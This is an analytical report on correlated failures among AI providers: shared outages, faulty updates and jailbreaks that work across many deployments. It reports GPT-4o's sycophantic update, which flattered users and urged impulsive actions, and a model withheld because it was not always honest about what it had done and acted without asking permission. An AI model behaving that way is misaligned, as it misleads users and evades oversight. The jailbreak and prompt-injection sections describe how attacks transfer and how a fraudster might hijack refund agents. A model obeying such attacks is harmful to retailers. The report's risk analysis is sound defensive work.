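If 1% of the downtime is shared, more than half of the calculated increase in risk disappears. The ratio stays above one even in the last row because four cloud providers give four separate chances of a large outage, while the common events give only one.

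The result could reverse if small groups of members shared a vendor. Suppose the 20 members bought their in-house software from six vendors, with three or four members each, and all their downtime came from vendors' faults. At least three members would then be down at once 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.93% in the cloud. This is an extreme case, but it shows that in-house systems do not necessarily fail independently. Retailers that host their own models might all use the same open-source inference engine or the same kind of chip.

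The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026) covers serious failures of information and communication technology at European financial firms. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, a third of the incidents, 1,056 in all, affected more than one country, and about 8% affected more than ten EU member states. Pillsbury notes that the report links this partly to firms' growing reliance on shared infrastructure and services.

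These figures make it hard to believe that the failures were completely independent, but they do not measure what share of them had a common cause. A single bank with branches in a dozen countries can cause an incident in all of them without any other bank failing. The figures also describe firms that already use the cloud, so they cannot show how often the same firms would have failed together without it.

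Some of the model's simplifications also make the cloud look worse. The model assumes that a provider's outage hits every client, although many outages are local. The calibration leaves out observations with no outages, which probably makes the systems in the data look less reliable than they were. Correcting for all this would shrink the ratio of 690, perhaps a great deal, but the ratio would probably stay above one unless the firms already shared suppliers as extensively as cloud customers do.

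### When simultaneous outages cost more

None of this matters much if 20 outages at once do no more harm than 20 separate ones. An earlier version of the model, in Bouveret and Harris (2020), in *Losses due to cyber risk and concentration risks related to Cloud providers*, expresses the trade-off as an inequality. Leaving fees aside, moving to the cloud raises total costs when

γ × (β − α) > τ − q × τ(cloud)

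Here α and β are the probabilities of a systemic event without and with the cloud, τ and τ(cloud) are the average downtimes, and q is the probability that a cloud outage brings down its clients. The cost of an ordinary hour of downtime is 1, and γ is the extra cost per firm when too many firms are down together. The left side is the added systemic cost, and the right side is the downtime that firms save.

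Bouveret and Harris assumed that clouds fail less often and recover faster, which would make the right side positive, but the later estimates showed slower recovery. If average downtimes are equal and every cloud outage reaches all clients, the right side is about zero, and any extra cost from simultaneous failure makes the cloud a net loss. If only half the outages reach the clients, the cloud is worse only when γ exceeds about 1, which means an hour of joint downtime costs a firm more than about twice as much as an hour of downtime alone.

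For clearing members, γ could be very large. Asensio and colleagues cite ESMA's 2020 stress test, which estimated that the default of two large counterparties could cost each of the two largest EU clearing houses about €1 billion. An outage that stops a member from posting collateral may trigger the same process, though it is not itself a default. The VoxEU column *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud* argues that outsourcing is likely to bring stability in the short and medium term while making catastrophic events more likely.

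For refund agents, γ is probably small. A three-hour refund delay does a shopper no more harm when shoppers at other stores are waiting too. Even ordinary financial incidents often cost little. Pillsbury reports that about 40% of the major ones in 2025 had no recorded cost, and another 10% cost less than €1,000.

The extra cost rises when the affected firms all need the same substitute. One retailer whose agent fails can hire temporary staff for the afternoon, but staffing agencies do not have enough people for a thousand retailers at once. A hospital group that loses its transcription model can borrow typists from another group only if that group's model is still working.

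### Google Cloud and Cloudflare in June 2025

A firm may buy from two companies without knowing that one of them depends on the other. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud began failing around the world. According to Google's incident report, a program that checks customers' permissions and usage limits crashed when it read a policy record with blank fields. Google's systems had copied the record to every region within seconds. Engineers disabled the faulty code in about 40 minutes, but in one large region the restarting programs all contacted the same database and overloaded it. Full recovery there took about two hours and 40 minutes.

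Cloudflare had an outage of almost two and a half hours on the same day. Many of its products read their settings from a storage service called Workers KV, and part of that service's data was stored on Google Cloud. A customer could reasonably have regarded Cloudflare as separate from Google, because it operates its own worldwide network.

One of those products was Workers AI, which runs models for Cloudflare's customers. It needed the stored settings to route requests, so requests to it failed while Google's interface to its Gemini models was also having trouble. A customer who used either service as a backup for the other could have lost both.

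A retailer's contract with Cloudflare might not reveal such a link. To find it, the retailer would have to ask which outside services Cloudflare needs to answer a request, and then ask the same about those services' suppliers. The answers also go out of date, because providers keep moving data and renting new capacity.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

The clearest recent case of rival AI providers failing together was on the morning of 3 September 2026, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had service problems. The times below are Pacific and come mostly from WIRED. The explanation for Claude's problems comes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

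| Service | Began | Ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | Outage at the Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17 | Routing error |

Claude had elevated error rates on several models, affecting its website, API and coding tool. Grok failed across its website, apps and API. A routing error at OpenAI locked some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool. Xinhua also mentions a second period of errors at OpenAI, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) says that OpenAI declared its problems resolved by 9:55. Users also complained about Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

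The first clue to a link came from Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, which blamed its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's tenants. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* says Anthropic agreed in May to rent "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) puts the rent at $1.25 billion a month.

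A fuller explanation appeared the following week. Construction work had accidentally affected a power transmission line serving the Memphis site, according to 杨 in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese-language article drawing on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. 杨 writes that SpaceX acknowledged knock-on effects for Anthropic and Google, which also rents capacity there. SpaceXAI's public apology had named neither company.

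We therefore know that the Memphis site failed, that this took Grok down, and that Anthropic rented capacity in Memphis. The same fault very likely caused Claude's errors, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. The two services failed within minutes of each other, and 杨's account also supports this explanation. Claude's notice came seven minutes before Grok's, but this is weak evidence of which failed first, since status pages record when a company posts a notice, not when its machines stop.

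The evidence for a link to OpenAI is much weaker. OpenAI gave a specific cause of its own, and its problems started 80 minutes after Claude's. WIRED notes that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare reported no outages that day, which makes a wider internet failure unlikely.

The overlap in time could be a coincidence. At the rates that Chu and colleagues measured, API incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would overlap by chance nearly three times a year, and more often if they cluster in working hours. Most such incidents are minor, so major ones overlap less often, but it has happened before. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* describes an earlier Tuesday morning when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity were all down, and it too suggested a larger problem with the internet.

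Most plausibly, one power fault disabled two rival services while a third failed for a separate reason. The effect on a customer would have depended on which suppliers it paired. A retailer that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have been without both from 6:30 to 9:16, nearly all of Claude's outage. A retailer with OpenAI as its backup would have lost both for 34 minutes at first, plus any time lost to the second round of errors. But its backup might have kept working throughout, because OpenAI's explanation concerned ChatGPT and Codex rather than the API that a refund agent would call.

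Some organisations did lose access to both of the largest suppliers. The status page of Duke University's technology office, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), recorded problems with Claude and OpenAI services on the same day. The office confirmed only in the afternoon, Eastern time, that the OpenAI problem was over, after Claude had recovered.

A retailer that reviewed its suppliers in April 2026 would have had no reason to connect Claude with Grok. Their developers competed, and Anthropic had several other sources of computing. By June, a careful review could have found the lease, because both companies had announced it. It would have been harder to learn how much of Claude's traffic depended on Memphis or how well protected the site was. 杨 reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX's first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the spare equipment usual at large cloud companies,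 so one fault could stop a whole cluster.

### Overload from redirected traffic

ITPro mentions another theory, from users who guessed that people who could not reach Claude or Grok that morning had switched to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. OpenAI mentioned a routing error, which does not support this theory but does not quite rule it out, since a surge in traffic can expose a routing fault that was harmless before. The delay before ChatGPT failed counts somewhat against the theory, because most people would have switched in the first few minutes. But the working day on the US West Coast was just beginning when ChatGPT failed, so more people may have switched by then.

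Whatever happened on 3 September, such overloads are possible, and simple arithmetic shows when they would occur. Suppose n providers have equal capacity, and each uses a share u of it. If one fails and all its customers move evenly to the others, each survivor must handle n ÷ (n − 1) times its normal load. It becomes overloaded if

u > (n − 1) ÷ n

If two providers of equal size are to cover for each other's outages, each can normally use at most 50% of its capacity. The limit is 67% with three providers, 75% with four and 90% with ten. A concentrated market therefore needs to keep a larger share of its capacity idle to survive the loss of one provider, and idle chips are expensive.

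ESMA's four-provider model implicitly depends on this spare capacity. When one provider fails, each of the other three takes on a third of its clients, so "instant" switching works only if all four normally run below 75% of capacity.

The condition is stricter when providers differ in size. If capacity is proportional to market share and a provider with share s fails, the others can absorb its traffic only if they normally use less than 1 − s of their capacity. With Menlo Ventures' 2026 market shares, the limit would be 69% if OpenAI failed and 45% if Anthropic did. These shares measure spending, which only roughly tracks traffic, but either leader would be hard to replace on short notice.

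In practice, only some customers have a backup ready. If a fifth of Anthropic's traffic moved, the load on the remaining providers would rise by about 24%, and they could cope if they normally ran below 80% of capacity. They would need more spare capacity as more firms arranged failover. A backup that works for the first hundred retailers may not work for all thousand, and one retailer's test on a quiet day will not reveal the problem.

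Overload is more likely because outages cluster in American working hours, when the other providers are probably busiest too. Agents also add to the load by retrying failed requests. If each displaced agent sends two requests for every one it needs answered, moving a fifth of Anthropic's traffic adds as much load as moving two fifths would without retries.

An overload can then spread. If four equal providers are each running at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other three face demand equal to 107% of their capacity. If the extra load crashes another, the remaining two face 160%. To prevent this, providers cap usage or give priority to existing customers, even though customers switching from a failed provider then find that their backup refuses their requests.

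The same arithmetic applies within one company. If Memphis supplied a share s of the computing behind Claude, losing it would overload Anthropic's remaining sites whenever they were using more than 1 − s of their capacity. Claude would then answer some requests and return errors on others, which resembles the partial outage that Anthropic announced. Anthropic has not said whether such an overload caused the outage.

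Providers can avoid a collapse by turning away excess requests in an orderly way, but some customers still go unserved. If one of four equal providers running at 90% of capacity failed and no customers switched, a quarter of all requests would go unanswered. If all the affected customers switched, the three remaining providers would have to turn away only a sixth of all requests, but many of those would come from customers whose own provider had never gone down.

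## How a faulty update changes behaviour in every deployment

A faulty update can reach customers who share no machines, because the provider installs the same change everywhere. In the refund example, the provider changed the model, but it could have caused the same wrong refusals by editing an instruction, altering the software that runs the model or carrying over a mistake from earlier training.

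Customers usually defend against a faulty update by pinning, which means requesting one fixed version of a model by its full name. The alternative is to request an alias, a name that the provider points at newer versions as they appear. How much pinning helps depends on how the fault reaches the customer.

### New weights

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change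 had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial could miss much the same problems as the training, because both relied on what people liked in the moment.

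By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted roughly five days in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

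Businesses that called a pinned version of GPT-4o through the API should have avoided the faulty update, because OpenAI offers dated snapshots to keep behaviour consistent. Those that used the alias chatgpt-4o-latest probably received it, since the alias supplied the model used in ChatGPT. Four weeks earlier, the software developer Willison (2025) had called this alias risky to build on because it tended to change without warning.

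### System prompts and default settings

A provider can also change behaviour without changing the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent in spring 2026.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Some users had complained that the model thought for so long that the tool seemed frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

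The second was a software bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

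On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between actions and normally 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. One test in a broader set then showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, but not the API. Pinning a model would not have helped users of those products, since the length limit affected three Claude models at once. A retailer that built its refund agent with the toolkit would have been exposed, even if another retailer using the same weights was unaffected because it had written its own software and called the API.

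Estimates of the decline differed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites the head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. Anthropic's 3% figure covers only the effect of the length limit on one test, so the two numbers don't contradict each other. Nolan also reports speculation that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic attributes the problems to specific technical causes and denies degrading its models on purpose, although lowering reasoning effort saves computing power whatever the motive.

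### Serving code

The third way a faulty update can change behaviour is through the serving system. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Even if the rate had stayed at 0.8% and each request had been independently at risk, a user would have had a 30% chance of being affected after about 45 requests. The routing was "sticky", so a customer's follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, which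 meant that fewer customers got bad answers than if each request had been routed independently, but those customers got more of them.

The second bug began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), a type of AI chip. The error sometimes gave unlikely tokens high probabilities, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in code.

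The third fault affected how Claude chooses each token, which it does by calculating a probability for every possible next token and picking among the most likely. The calculation used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden a deeper fault in the fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. In late August engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then succeed one time and fail the next, and the fault came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

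Pinning a dated model version did not protect developers from any of this. At the time, Anthropic promised them that dated versions "are identical across all platforms and do not change". The weights stayed the same, but the answers changed. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic now promises only that the weights behind a model's name stay fixed. The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks the tokens, may change.

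Retailers that host their own models can also decide when to update the serving software, but the software may have faults from the start. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, with many overlapping requests. They found 15 potential vulnerabilities. Seven involved corrupted data or requests that leaked into one another, and the engines' developers confirmed all seven. In one example, the model gave, without hedging, a value left in memory by somebody else's request, and the server reported no error.

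### What varied hardware did for Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's graphics processors as well as on TPUs. This variety limited the output corruption, because only TPU servers had the misconfiguration. Customers who bought Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service did not get the corrupted text. They also largely escaped the misrouting, which peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Separate routing systems, rather than different chips, probably protected them from the misrouting.

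The same variety made the bugs harder to find. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not seem to point to one cause. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility justified slower development and a worse customer experience.

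Suppose a provider splits its traffic equally among three platforms, and each platform's software has one serious fault a year. As in the ESMA model of outages, the average customer has as many bad days as on a single platform, but fewer customers have them at the same time. But if using three platforms doubles the time needed to diagnose a fault, the average customer has twice as many bad days.

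### Reward signals that outlast a model

A mistake in training can also affect models a provider has not yet built. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The rise did not look alarming, but the mentions became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 the following spring.

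ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers. OpenAI then found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward signal for this personality tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them.

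The reward applied only when the model was playing the Nerdy character, but during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI explains that such a habit can reinforce itself when the model's answers become examples for later training, because a model trained on them uses the favoured words more readily. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins.

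OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When staff tested that model in Codex, they noticed the goblins at once and added an instruction to suppress them.

This route affects everyone who adopts the later model, including businesses that never offered a nerdy personality. Pinning an older version only delays the problem until the customer upgrades. Mentioning goblins in a refund email does little harm, but if a reward favoured refusing difficult claims, that behaviour could spread in the same way and would be much harder to spot.

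### How far customers can rely on a version name

Customers cannot easily check that pinning works, even where it should. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a way to pin a snapshot, and only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. The Chinese developer DeepSeek served ten documented releases under the same name, deepseek-chat, over 19 months. No provider gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety tests.

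Providers can also repair a model without changing its name, so the name alone does not guarantee constant behaviour. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures, and advised customers who used images to rerun their tests.

Outsiders can detect some changes cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate, so the test averages them over many requests in two periods and calculates

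S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

A large S is evidence that the model or its serving system has changed. Checking one model every hour costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint a year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and all but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies serve.

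The method cannot show whether a change is harmful, and no provider confirmed any of the suspected changes. It would also have had difficulty detecting the early misrouting of Claude, because an hourly check between 5 and 29 August would have sent 576 requests, of which only four or five would have reached the wrong servers. A test of the API would not have detected changes to Claude Code's prompts. Log probabilities are unavailable for some newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, though *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a low-cost test for ordinary users with only black-box access.

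### How long the faults lasted

The companies' own accounts give the following dates. Anthropic did not publish separate dates for the first reports of most of its faults.

| Fault | Start | First reports | Confirmed cause | Repair | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | Combined training changes (early assessment) | 28–29 April | Not published |
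| Claude misrouting | 5 August 2025 | August; spike on the 29th | Routing error | 4 September; fully rolled out by the 18th | 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| Claude corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | Not separate | TPU misconfiguration | 2 September | Not published |
| Claude token selection | 25–26 August 2025 | Not separate | Compiler bug | 4–12 September | Not published |
| Claude Code effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | Lower default | 7 April | Most users kept the default |
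| Claude Code lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not separate | Bug in clearing old reasoning | 10 April | Sessions resumed after an hour idle |
| Claude Code length limit | 16 April 2026 | Not separate | System prompt | 20 April | Not published |
| Goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | Reward for Nerdy personality | From March 2026 | Not published |

Apart from the goblins, these faults lasted between four days and about five weeks. Willison (2025) mentions a 56.5-hour fault in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which may be the Opus part of the text corruption. Even that is 20 times the average length of Anthropic's API incidents in Chu and colleagues' data. The comparison is rough because companies rarely write up a fault that few people noticed. Some of the unreported faults were presumably brief, and others may be ongoing.

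Integrity failures seem to last longer than outages, even when there are early signs of them. The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days, longer than any other dated fault, although Anthropic had announced the change inside the product and users objected soon afterwards. The company took a month to accept that it had made the wrong trade-off, whereas nobody has to be persuaded that an outage needs fixing.

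In the other cases, the signals were weak or misleading. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March and at first could not tell them from normal variation in feedback. Nolan reports that the company initially implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. For the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company opened a public incident only in the first week of September, about four weeks after the misrouting began. GPT-4o's flattery produced favourable ratings.

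Providers can be almost certain of an outage when a thousand users report one, but they have some reason to be sceptical of complaints about quality, which may have several causes. When users said that OpenAI's coding agent was getting worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found smaller issues and shifts in behaviour but no single large fault.

Faults were fixed faster when the signals were clearer. Corrupted text, which anyone could see, lasted eight days, compared with 30 for the misrouting. The length limit lasted four days because engineers were already searching for the causes of earlier complaints. Once OpenAI was sure about GPT-4o, it changed the prompt within hours. Most of these faults also affected people who were reading the model's work as it appeared. The retailers' refund agents work unattended, and a shopper who receives one wrong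 refusal has nothing to compare it with, so two weeks may be an optimistic guess.

### Staged rollout

The standard precaution is to give a change to a small share of customers, watch the results and then widen the release. If the provider in the refund example had started with 1% of the retailers, the fault would have caused 240 wrong refusals a day instead of 24,000.

Whether anyone would have noticed depends on the size of the fault. Suppose the agents normally refuse a share p of requests, and the provider wants to detect a rise of d. For the rise to stand out from chance by two standard errors, it needs roughly

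requests = 4 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If p is 20% and the new version adds five percentage points, 256 requests are enough to detect the rise, and the ten trial retailers would handle that many in less than an hour and a half. If the fault instead affects 0.8% of requests and causes a wrong refusal in a tenth of those, the rise is only 0.08 points. Detecting it would take a million requests, or about seven months of data from the same ten retailers.

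The misrouting of Claude requests was in effect an accidental staged rollout, affecting under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests for 24 days. Nobody found it before an unrelated change made it 20 times as common. Anthropic says its tests were not sensitive enough to catch it, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

A trial also can't detect problems it doesn't measure. Adding users to the GPT-4o trial would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the new version. The fault that made Claude Code lose its reasoning appeared only after an hour's break, which a short test session would not include. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the fault harder to reproduce. InfoQ (2026) attributes the failure of Anthropic's internal testing partly to staff using different versions of the tool from those customers used.

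Several staged changes at once can cause the same confusion as varied hardware. The three Claude Code changes reached different groups on different schedules, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic now plans to gradually roll out any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, with a "soak period" in which the change runs for some time before wider release. It will also have more of its staff use the public version. These measures should make slow faults easier to catch, as long as the provider keeps a clear record of who received which change and when.

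Some faults are large enough to catch before any customer sees them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, even when user trials looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI evidently had some way to detect these problems, whereas the specific tests that would have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy did not exist at launch.

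Customers can also test updates themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that a business set its own safety and performance standards and automatically block any model update that fails them. A retailer could run a few hundred past refund requests through the updated model, including some that depend on the misread clause, and compare its decisions with the earlier ones. The provider is unlikely to have tested that clause for every retailer. If retailers upgrade at different times, the first to find the fault can warn the others.

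This works for new weights, and for inherited habits that the retailer thinks to test. It cannot stop a change to the provider's serving code, which takes effect without the retailer's consent. Rerunning the same tests every night would help someone notice such a change sooner. A retailer can keep an old version only until the provider retires it, and everyone still using that version has to switch by the same date.

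## Jailbreaks and other security weaknesses shared by many deployments

Pinning a model version protects a retailer from some faulty updates, but it preserves any weakness the version already has. The best-studied weaknesses are jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its provider trained it to refuse. A related attack, indirect prompt injection, hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. A fraudster who finds a message that makes one refund agent ignore its return policy can try the same message on the other 999 retailers' agents.

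### One model behind many deployments

The message has a good chance of working on other deployments of the same model version because they all use the same weights. Anyone can buy access to the model, so the fraudster can develop an attack without testing it on a retailer, and the retailers may see only the finished version.

An attack may fail, because models choose their words partly at random and each retailer surrounds the message with different text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 models. When the organisers later repeated a selection of the successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Failed attempts do little to hinder a fraudster who can send a message twice or to several shops.

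A retailer's own instructions to the model can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. Information Security Buzz describes tests by the security start-up SPLX, which tried more than 1,000 hostile prompts on two OpenAI models. With no system prompt, 89% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5, and a basic system prompt cut that to 43%. For GPT-4o, the rate was 71% with no system prompt, 19% with a basic one and 3% with a hardened one. These rates probably understate how often a person who adapts their attacks would succeed, because a fixed list of prompts is an easier test.

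Filters that screen inputs and answers also help, but not reliably. Palo Alto Networks tested finished consumer products, which it expected to have strong safeguards beyond those in the underlying models, and found that all of them could still be jailbroken.

Permissions limit the damage even if the attacker controls everything the model writes. If the payment software refuses any refund above $50 without a person's approval, each successful message costs a retailer at most $50. One such message at each of a thousand retailers could still cost them up to $50,000 in total. The retailers also can't count on noticing the attacks. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it, and 8,648 attacks still succeeded.

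### How far attacks transfer

An attack developed on one model transfers if it also works on another. In a classic 2023 demonstration, Zou and colleagues used a computer search to build attacks on two open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco. These attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude 1, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), though those models are now obsolete.

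The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned that two jailbreaks worked with almost the same wording on rival services. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the other affected seven of those eight. The center considered each jailbreak low severity on its own and said various vendors had changed their services to block them.

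Dziemian and colleagues recently ran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against 15 models. Two other studies started from a small open-weight model in Alibaba's Qwen family. *JailBound* (2026) used text attacks, while *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images.

| Attacks developed on | Tested on | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
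| All 13 competition models | Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| All 13 competition models | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| All 13 competition models | Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| All 13 competition models | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Each of the other models | 44% to 81% | Dziemian and colleagues |
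| Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% | *JailBound* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% | *JailBound* |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% | *JailBound* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | GPT-5 | 26% (24% with no attack) | *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks* |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (30% with no attack) | *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks* |

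Attacks evidently transfer much more easily from well-defended models to weaker ones than the other way. The 2.5% success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 overstates how often attacks found on other models worked on it, because the set included 44 attacks that entrants had found on Opus. If half of those 44 worked again, only about 45 of the other 2,635 did, or 1.7%. Attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time on every other model, whereas ordinary attempts in the competition succeeded at most 8.5% of the time on any model. The sample of 44 attacks is small, but the difference is very large.

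In the image study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with harmful requests more often without the attack than with it, so the attack's 20% success rate was not evidence that it transferred. Some of *JailBound*'s successes may likewise be requests that the model would have answered anyway. *SoK* (2026), a survey that compares many attack methods, puts the average transfer rate of the best one at about 43%.

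*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) finds that a jailbreak developed on one model is more likely to work on another if it works strongly on the first and the two models represent text internally in similar ways. Training the first model on the second one's answers to harmless questions increased transfer. Buying from a different company therefore gives less protection if its model represents text in much the same way. Whether two models share a developer may be a poor guide to this similarity. In *JailBound*, attacks developed on a Qwen model worked slightly less often on a smaller Qwen model than on models from Mistral and 01.AI.

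One person can threaten several providers. Dziemian and colleagues found that a single competition entrant had submitted a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. Entrants could reuse attacks that had worked on other models, which may inflate the transfer rates. They also saw the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, so the competition's success rates are best read as upper bounds.

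### The argument from software monoculture

Computer security researchers had a version of this debate two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. A trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft's market power published the report, though the association says the seven security experts reached their conclusions independently.

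Their argument is partly about incentives. An attack is worth developing if

share of deployments × number of deployments × chance of success × gain from each > cost of finding the attack

Suppose an attack on refund agents costs $10,000 to find, always works and yields $50 from each retailer. If a provider serves 100 of the thousand retailers, attacking it brings in $5,000, so the attack isn't worth finding. If the provider serves 550, the attack brings in $27,500. A larger share thus makes an attack both more likely and more damaging. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Geer made the same point about Windows, which ran on nearly all desktops and so attracted nearly all the attacks.

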